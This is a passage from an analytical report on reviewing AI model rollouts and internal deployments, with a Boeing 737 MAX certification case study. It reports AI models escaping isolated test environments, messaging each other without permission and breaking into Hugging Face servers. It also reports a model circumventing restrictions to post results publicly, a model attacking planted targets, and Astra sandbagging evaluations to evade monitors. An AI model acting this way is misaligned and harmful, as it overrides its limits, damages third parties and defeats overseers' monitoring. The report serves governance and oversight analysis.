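| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 10 | above 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 333 million | 1,000 | practically certain |

For a service with a billion users, a 1% rollout reaches 10 million people. The company would probably learn of a harm that affects one user in a million, but only because about ten people had suffered it. That may be an acceptable way to find out about a rude reply, but if the harm is a death, the company has launched a dangerous product, however small the rollout. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, raised a similar objection, telling Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

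The bound also depends on someone noticing the incidents. If only one incident in ten reaches the team, zero reports from 1,000 testers rules out only incident rates above 3%. Parakhin's "zero" was a count of the complaints his team had found.

Testers may also behave differently from later users. A thousand employees of one company are likely to use a model for similar work, so they provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated people. Short trials will miss faults that emerge in long conversations, and vetted testers reveal almost nothing about how criminals will use the product. It is also wrong to assume a constant rate of misuse per user, because one person who finds a way around the safeguards can share it with everyone else.

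Rare and severe harms therefore call for tests that create the dangerous situation before outsiders get access. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built such a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where the break-in had happened. It placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure and watched whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A few hundred trials of this kind can reveal more about the behavior than millions of ordinary chats. The rule of three still applies to Astra's zero, and the result covers only situations that resemble the test.

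### When limited access is the safeguard

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the company gave access to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers instead of releasing the model generally, and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools.

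Microsoft's test in India limited how many people were exposed to GPT-4, but living in India had no bearing on whether the model was safe for someone to use. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos based on the danger it had identified. The defenders could use the model to repair flaws, and the limit was supposed to keep it from people who would exploit them. Who has access to such a tool matters more than how many people do, since one capable attacker could cause enormous damage. Reports soon emerged that unauthorized users had gained access, so a reviewer would have to examine how Anthropic enforced the limit as well as why it chose it. Anthropic's own staff had also been using the model for weeks before the infrastructure providers received it.

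OpenAI limited some functions of Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, two days before the general release, OpenAI announced that a small group of alpha testers would be the first to get access for advanced cybersecurity work. Access would then expand through Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders. General users would get a version with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into prohibited cyber assistance, this version refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest.

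Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organizations trying to repair their systems during a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Only the advanced functions had a limited release. Astra itself had a full launch, and by September 4 Microsoft was offering it through Foundry, its AI platform for businesses, according to *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026). The small alpha group therefore did not justify a lighter review of the general version.

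OpenAI had assessed the danger and tested safeguards before the first stage, which is the clearest difference from the Indian test. The September 1 announcement gave the order in which groups would get the advanced functions, but not what the alpha testers would have to find, or not find, before defenders in Daybreak Blue could get them. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos also shows that it took the danger seriously, but a reviewer would still want the conditions for wider access in writing.

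An outside body may control access to one model but not another, even at the same company. In June 2026, Altman told staff that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). OpenAI's product team therefore could not widen access alone. But even a long list of trustworthy customers would not show that GPT-5.6 was ready for the public, because approving a customer is different from approving a model.

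Just Security proposed giving regulators the power to test a model and pause its release, but only once the developer wanted to make it "broadly available". This would leave companies free to experiment, but it would also recreate the problem of gradual rollouts, because a company could expand from one country to five without agreeing that the model had become broadly available. The proposal would need to define the term by a number of users, or count a model as broadly available once the first member of the public can use it.

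### What would have stopped the next stage?

A reviewer should ask for the stopping conditions and check that the team wrote them before it saw the results. "We will monitor feedback" is too vague. The team should name an event or a rate, such as one confirmed case of the model helping with a real attack, and say whether the company will respond by pausing the expansion or withdrawing the model. The stage also has to include enough users and last long enough to detect the problem. If the team set a limit of one incident per 100,000 users and tried the product on 1,000, finding no incidents would not show that the product met the limit.

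A reviewer also needs to establish who checked the complaints. Someone had to read them, recognize a serious one and have the authority to stop the rollout, and these may have been three different people. In the Indian trial, the customer service representative who saw Gupta's post apparently did not know what to do with it. A reviewer can test the process by filing a realistic complaint, with the company's permission, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can halt the expansion.

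The rollout history should show whether the company ever halted a rollout at any stage. One uninterrupted rollout proves little, because the product may have been fine. If dozens went ahead on schedule, the reviewer should look for any that met a stopping condition and find out who let them continue. A pause is good evidence that the process can work, especially if it delayed a launch the company badly wanted. Microsoft's cap on Bing chats was a real correction, but it came after the preview had opened and the chatbot's behavior had become front-page news.

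## Whether the model was in use inside the company before review

A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model it builds. They may have worked with it for weeks before anyone plans a rollout, so a review required only before public release misses all of this use.

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that deploying a model internally can also be riskier than releasing the same model to the public. Customers get a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, with filters and usage limits, while staff may get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Staff may also let the model read the company's code, change experimental software, start training runs or direct other models, and some staff can rewrite its standing instructions.

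Developers have strong reasons to use their best models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A faulty model used for such work could damage the company's systems or pass its faults to its successor, even if no customer ever used it.

### Testing or work

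A company has to run a model to review it, so a rule on internal use before review has to distinguish testing the model from using it for work. A reviewer can look for four signs to tell the two apart.

| | Suggests testing | Suggests work |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A short list of named testers | Whole departments, or anyone who asks |
| Tasks | Chosen to reveal something about the model | Jobs that staff would have had to do anyway |
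| Permissions | An isolated computer with nothing valuable on it | Company code, training systems, live passwords |
| Dependence on output | People read the answers only to judge the model | Products, experiments or new models rely on the answers |

The most revealing sign is probably whether employees depended on the model for their work. The company had deployed the model, whatever the project was called, if withdrawing it would have made engineers miss their deadlines, but was still testing it if only an evaluation report would have been late. Access logs show who used a model and with what permissions, and code repositories often record which changes it wrote.

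Some cases fall in between. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It was told to post some results only on the company's messaging service, but it got past its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

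OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so testing should include limited internal use. That is a good argument for a small, closely monitored trial. But staff had also come to value the model for their work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved" system at a cost to "internal acceleration". By the test of dependence, OpenAI had already deployed the model on a small scale. The pause counts in OpenAI's favor, because it shows that someone could withdraw a tool that colleagues wanted to keep.

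A company may use a model internally for weeks before announcing it. Anthropic first deployed a version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, according to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced Mythos Preview about six weeks later. Anthropic could have tested the model before giving it to staff, so the gap does not prove that it skipped a check. But a review completed just before the announcement would have come about six weeks too late to govern internal use. A reviewer should compare the date of each test result with the date staff got access.

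### What companies required in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reports developers' answers to a survey question about whether outside safety tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment. One company said the tests had finished before deployment, and another said after. A third had completed only the tests for cyberattack skills, scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals) and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) beforehand.

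The companies' rules varied just as much. One had no formal risk management for internal deployments, while another required the same effort as for external ones. OpenAI cited the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires while a Critical-level model is being developed. It had no Critical models then, so it named no safeguard for the models its staff were using.

Two companies restricted helpful-only models to staff who had a research need, and gave them access for a limited time. Only one reported logging all internal use and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. None reported analyzing every internal interaction for abnormal activity. These answers describe policies, so a reviewer would still need logs to see whether staff followed them.

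Earlier that year, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) had recommended that developers explicitly extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment. It called for companies to test a model for scheming, and to test their own ability to control it, before staff began using it.

### What the law covers

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps in all four.

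| | Unclear scope | One-time assessment | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Research before release is exempt, but a company's "own use" can count as putting a system into service | Companies reassess after significant changes, and decide which changes are significant | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Internal use is covered, but "extensively" has no definition | Companies send quarterly summaries and review their frameworks yearly | The state gets summaries without test data and has no register of developers |
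| RAISE Act | The wording is the same, but the model must have a link to New York | The schedule is the same | Developers must register, but need not list their internal models |
| Federal bill | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody | Deployment is a single event | Officials can demand code, data and model weights, but must know whom to ask |

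The two state laws deal with internal use most directly. Their definition of "deploy" leaves out use inside the company, but both laws add separate duties for it. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

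Neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of users, the hours of use, the model's access to other systems or the company's reliance on the model's work. If 30 researchers let a model run thousands of experiments, the company could argue that 30 users are too few to count as extensive use, even though the model is doing most of the research. A reviewer should ask for the company's own definition and check that it was written before the decision in question. The duties apply only to frontier models, so California's internal-use rules do not cover the Claude models below the computing threshold.

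To avoid the problem, the European Code applies its duties throughout a model's life, but it lets each company set its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could classify its internal environment as low-risk and so escape the stricter safeguards.

Even a thorough assessment can soon go out of date. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a system is assessed in January, and the company then fine-tunes it every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change seemed large enough to report. Staff can also make several variants of an assessed model and develop each one separately.

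The Code's approach is better here because new tools or more computing power can trigger a fresh evaluation. But a company must update its safety case only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have "materially undermined" the old one. California and New York rely more on regular schedules, and SB 53 lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it informs the state in writing.

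All of this is harder to enforce because outsiders lack information. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can report problems with a released model, but hardly any outsiders see a model that only staff use. A regulator may need to know a model's size and abilities to establish that a law applies, but have no power to demand those facts until it has done so. New York's register helps partly by identifying the developers. California's whistleblower protections and both states' incident reports also help, though the reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

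Kwon and Casper analyzed legal texts in January 2026, so their paper shows what companies could do under these rules, but not whether any company had done it. One remedy they suggest is to base legal duties on what a model does, such as doing work the company relies on, having access to sensitive systems or running with reduced safeguards. Companies could not then avoid those duties by relabeling the work as "research", but regulators would still depend on what companies told them. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it would be a less accurate measure of the danger.

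### The Hugging Face break-in

Six months after that paper, an internal model did serious damage outside its company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July break-in at Hugging Face to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never planned to release. During cybersecurity tests, copies of the model escaped their isolated environment, exchanged messages without permission and searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and that OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

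By the four signs above, this was mostly testing. A review requirement that applied only when staff began using the model for work would not have covered it. The danger came from running a capable model with tools and reduced safeguards in an environment less secure than OpenAI believed, and it did not depend on whether anyone needed the model's answers.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to reduce the safeguards, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can run without making the model refuse. OpenAI left these tests unmonitored because, by its own account, it underestimated the model. It therefore relied on its estimate of the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

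OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim does not show how well the system it had in July would have worked. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests.

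Better monitoring might still have failed, because staff did not act on the warnings they had. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the tests resumed. The response leaders did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Six days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

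The incident also exposed uncertainty about whether reporting rules cover models used only internally. The Next Web reported that Europe's rules might not apply to the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only inside the company. But Kwon and Casper read the Code of Practice as requiring companies to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. A developer deciding this during an emergency would have an obvious interest in the reading that doesn't require a report.

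Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported.

### New checks before internal use

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

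These rules fix much of what went wrong in July. But they still depend on someone judging whether a model is as capable as Sol, and OpenAI has already misjudged one model. It would be safer to monitor every new model that has tools until tests show that it is less capable than Sol.

The changes delayed the company's work. OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and did not restart its largest training run until August 28. A pause in a company's most valuable work is better evidence that its review process works than a new policy.

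In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate internal-deployment risks in advance. On September 3, OpenAI announced that it had added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models. This means staff cannot start using such a model until it has passed tests of whether it behaves as intended and stays within its limits. A reviewer would want to see the pass mark, the names of those who can overrule a failure, and proof that the result came before any employee got access.

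Passing such a test is useful but limited evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this unprompted, and its other tests suggested the model was better behaved than Sol. Still, a model that can hide its abilities could pass an evaluation it should have failed, so monitoring has to continue after staff get access.

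Anthropic said in August that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That assurance is hard to accept without details, because Anthropic itself has reported a model hacking real systems. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews, which examine the argument that a model's risks are acceptable, to some large-scale internal deployments of models that reached its thresholds for AI research ability. Much like California's "extensively", "large-scale" leaves unclear how much internal use would require a review.

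### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei opposed a general pause in AI development but argued that companies had to slow down.

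He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent a rapid cycle in which each model builds a stronger successor with little human understanding or control.

Anthropic volunteered to try a much shorter version, in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

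In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these waits would delay advances in AI. Lifland projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland called the estimates highly uncertain but welcomed the idea and recommended a longer wait.

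In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer inadequate and argued that companies needed to stop. He assumed that Claude might go from the start of rapid self-improvement to a far more dangerous level in six more generations, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

The wording of a waiting period may matter as much as its length. Lifland's projection for the longer wait generously assumed it would apply to every incremental improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its models in small steps could argue that none of them was significant. Anthropic's commitment sensibly allows safety research and ordinary business tasks, but someone has to decide whether repairing the software that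 trains its models counts as improving future ones. A reviewer could check whether Anthropic blocked the model's access to training systems for those 14 days or only asked staff to avoid certain projects.

A delay is most useful if the company assesses the model's risks during that time and can extend the delay if the results are bad. Two weeks in which nobody examines the model would not count as a review, because they would slow the company down without revealing any of the model's faults.

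### When only the public has to wait

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause protects the public from misuse while the company works on safeguards. But if staff keep using those models, the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use will grow.

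*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this gap is dangerous in itself. If a misaligned model does AI research inside a company, it can shape its successors before anyone outside has seen it, so a review at public release comes too late. A wide gap also concentrates power in a few companies and leaves everyone else less time to understand the technology or defend against it. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal deployment. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests public release before companies use them for that research.

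The author was far from certain that delaying release did more harm than good, and the essay acknowledges serious objections to that view. Public release gives criminals access too, and if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, even a short delay may matter a great deal. Rival developers can also use a released model for their own AI research, which could speed up the race. And some internal use helps a company learn whether a model is trustworthy, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

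Anthropic had set its Fable 5 model to give some people working on advanced AI a weaker model without telling them. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the reverse, that everyone except the leading developer should be free to use the top-ranked model for frontier AI work (Fortune, 2026). The leader would lose the advantage of using its best model to build the next one, but every competitor could use that model to catch up, and the proposal would do nothing about misuse.

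The case against delaying a release is strongest when the main danger is the model's influence on its successors, and weakest when the main danger is misuse by outsiders. Mythos posed at least the danger of misuse, so limiting public access made sense even though staff were already using the model. When a company says it is delaying a release for safety, a reviewer should ask which danger it means and what restrictions it placed on its own staff on the same date.

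## Whether the change was classified correctly: Boeing and MCAS

A company may review a product before anyone uses it but review it too lightly because someone misclassified the change, often years earlier and with little information. The best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and its MCAS software. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

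Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. They criticized Boeing, but they quoted its internal emails and meeting notes at length, so readers can check their interpretation.

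### What MCAS did

In 2011, Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Because the new engines were larger and the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. At high angles the MAX tended to pitch up further, and in one required test maneuver, a tightening high-speed turn, the control column became easier to pull, although FAA rules called for a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but the vanes did not solve the problem, so the company turned to software.

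MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A sensor on one side of the nose measured the angle of attack.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second until it reached a set limit.
4. If the pilots used their trim switches to move the stabilizer back and the reading stayed high, MCAS started again a few seconds later.

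The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. In both crashes, that sensor gave falsely high readings. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. When the FAA (2020) reviewed the modified aircraft for its return to service, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

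Four classifications determined how closely anyone examined this system.

| What Boeing and the FAA had to classify | The class they used | What a different class would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | A change to an existing design | A review of the whole aircraft under current rules |
| The function | An addition to Speed Trim, an older system | More attention from FAA specialists |
| A false activation | Major or hazardous, depending on the flight conditions | If catastrophic, no reliance on a single sensor |
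| Pilot training | Level B, without a simulator | Simulator sessions, at a cost to airlines and Boeing |

### An old certificate for a changed aircraft

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the FAA can amend an existing certificate unless the changes are so extensive that it must investigate the design almost from the beginning. In 2012, Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate to cover the MAX. It listed 201 significant changes from the previous model, including 94 to aircraft systems, and briefly mentioned MCAS as one of the software changes.

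Under the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, meet current safety standards. The rest of the aircraft can stay under older ones. The manufacturer can also seek an exception for a changed part if meeting the newest standard would be impractical or would add little to safety. This approach makes sense because parts with millions of hours of safe use rarely need a fresh investigation, and manufacturers would improve old aircraft less often if every improvement meant certifying the whole aircraft again.

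The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed expert assessment of how the rule worked in this case. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule dealt well with separate changes but poorly with interactions between them.

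The rule did not require anyone to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, for example, because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS only read their signal without affecting them. But a faulty reading that would have caused false warnings on the older 737 could now make MCAS push the nose down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine anything that could affect a changed part. It criticized the FAA's guidance on when a design needs a new certificate, because the guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not count new software or new demands on the crew as substantial.

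The system that alerts pilots to problems was also old. Boeing obtained an exception from parts of a newer FAA rule on crew alerts after arguing that full compliance would be impractical. The Joint Authorities Technical Review listed the paragraphs of the rule that the MAX met, and the list does not include the one that requires designers to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

On the accident flights, one bad sensor set off several alerts at once, including a stall warning that shook the control column. Boeing was relying on pilots to recognize a false MCAS activation within seconds, and the other alerts made that harder. So although the exception did not make MCAS push the nose down, the people who decided on the exception and the people who classified MCAS each needed to know about both.

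Congress later barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a fully compliant alerting system. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

### "An addition to Speed Trim"

Earlier 737s already had Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer automatically to keep the aircraft stable at low speeds. In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss whether to present MCAS as part of Speed Trim. They complained in a company database that every new "buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training, and suggested looking into dropping the name MCAS.

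A June 7 email summarized what Boeing staff had decided. According to the email, if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". Staff would keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim. They also planned to give European regulators a consistent presentation. An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

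The description was technically accurate, because MCAS was part of the Speed Trim system. But MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the older function, and for a different purpose. Manufacturers normally use the stabilizer to trim an aircraft, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS used it to change how the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a new use that the regulations had not accounted for.

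Boeing had used a system called MCAS once before, on the KC-46, a military refueling aircraft. That version took readings from at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. The 737 MAX version had none of these protections when it entered service, so the earlier use on the tanker was weak evidence that MCAS was familiar technology. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the differences made MCAS novel on the MAX, and that someone should have clearly told the FAA's technical staff.

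The most troubling thing about the 2013 meeting is that the group began with the burden of calling MCAS new and then chose a description that would avoid it. A reviewer who finds notes like these need only ask how the group would have classified the change if every class had carried the same burden, and does not have to prove that the description was false.

Some of the evidence favors Boeing. No senior official attended the meeting, and the group recorded its reasoning in a company compliance database, which people planning a fraud would be unlikely to do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it hard to tell whether Boeing's later silence about MCAS was deliberate deception or poor judgment.

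### How dangerous would a failure be?

Aircraft engineers sort failures into classes that include minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The worse the class, the rarer the failure has to be. Under FAA guidance, no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

On November 1, 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about flight simulator tests in which the stabilizer moved on its own during a tightening turn. One of the two company pilots tested, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would respond quickly enough for Boeing to classify the failure as hazardous, or whether it should "step up to catastrophic".

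Boeing could not have justified relying on a single sensor if it had classified the failure as catastrophic. It classified the failure as hazardous in this kind of turn and major in ordinary flight. Its engineers reported the 10-second result in six internal documents between July 2015 and June 2018, but Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of anyone sharing those documents with the FAA. No rule specifically required Boeing to share them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, said he had not known about the slow reaction, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

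Test pilots usually know which malfunction is coming, so one very slow response was good reason to investigate further, even though two pilots are too few to show how often airline crews would react slowly. Boeing instead assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognize a problem and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported those figures and several that contradicted them, including a NASA study of working airline pilots.

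Boeing's probability calculation was also questionable. A hazardous failure should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing multiplied the chance that MCAS would fail by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the unusual conditions where the failure was hazardous. MCAS could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The review team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which test flights to make and should not have counted toward this limit.

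A failure's class can also depend on a single warning light. According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, the loss of MCAS would be a major failure unless the crew were told about it ("With annunciation, failure is minor"). Boeing had drawn up a dedicated MCAS light in 2012 but dropped it and relied on the existing Speed Trim failure light, although the same notes described Speed Trim as "not all that reliable".

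This light would have indicated that MCAS had failed to activate. In both crashes MCAS did activate, so the light probably would not have warned either crew, though pilots would at least have learned from it that MCAS existed. A reviewer should check that any feature used to justify a lower class is still in the finished product.

### March 30, 2016

The FAA has five levels of training for pilots who move from one version of an aircraft to another. Level A can be as little as reading a bulletin. Level B adds a lecture or computer lesson and a short test. Levels C and D use increasingly realistic training devices, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

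Years before the MAX's design was final, Boeing had set a goal of no more than Level B training, with at most 16 hours. This mattered to airlines because simulator time is expensive. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In May 2013, Teal listed an autopilot change required by MCAS among the risks to the Level B goal.

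In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. At a meeting scheduled for 8:00 a.m. on March 30, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and tilt the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. At 11:16 that morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed.

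Forkner's statement described the old version much better than the new one. The original MCAS activated only with both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force, a combination that airline passengers almost never experience. At low speed, the redesigned version did not need the g-force, so one false sensor reading could set it off during an ordinary climb. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have reached the old limit in about two seconds but took about nine to reach the new one. A pilot who took longer than the assumed four seconds to respond would therefore face a much larger movement than before.

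The request also weakened the case for the hazard class. In 2012, the engineer had asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would react in time. Boeing could argue that this meant general training for a runaway stabilizer, which every 737 pilot already had. But the accident flights looked different from a typical runaway because MCAS stopped and started, and the crew also had to deal with other alerts. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to that combination, according to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator.

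Boeing's engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015, one of them asked by email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly counteracted a test pilot's trim inputs, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

Participants in a June 22 meeting decided that false readings did not require a redesign, because other systems would also react and MCAS was "small in comparison". The limit had quadrupled less than three months earlier. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one, and that this reasoning did not appear in the formal certification records.

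### How accurate statements misled the regulator

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information reached separate groups in pieces, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do. Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the older 737, with the description of MCAS spread among them. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds.

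When a design raises an unusual question, the FAA and the manufacturer can work through it in a formal document called an issue paper. They wrote 88 for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would probably have required one if its specialists had known the details. Writing it would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

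The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 report quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing's early briefings had presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not focus on it and its engineers did not discuss it with Boeing in more detail. Because the early classification reduced the attention MCAS received, anyone reviewing it was less likely to notice that the classification was wrong.

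After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. A draft of its findings acknowledged gaps in the information from Boeing but identified no "noncompliances", so a reviewer who looked only for broken rules would have approved the MAX again.

### The replies

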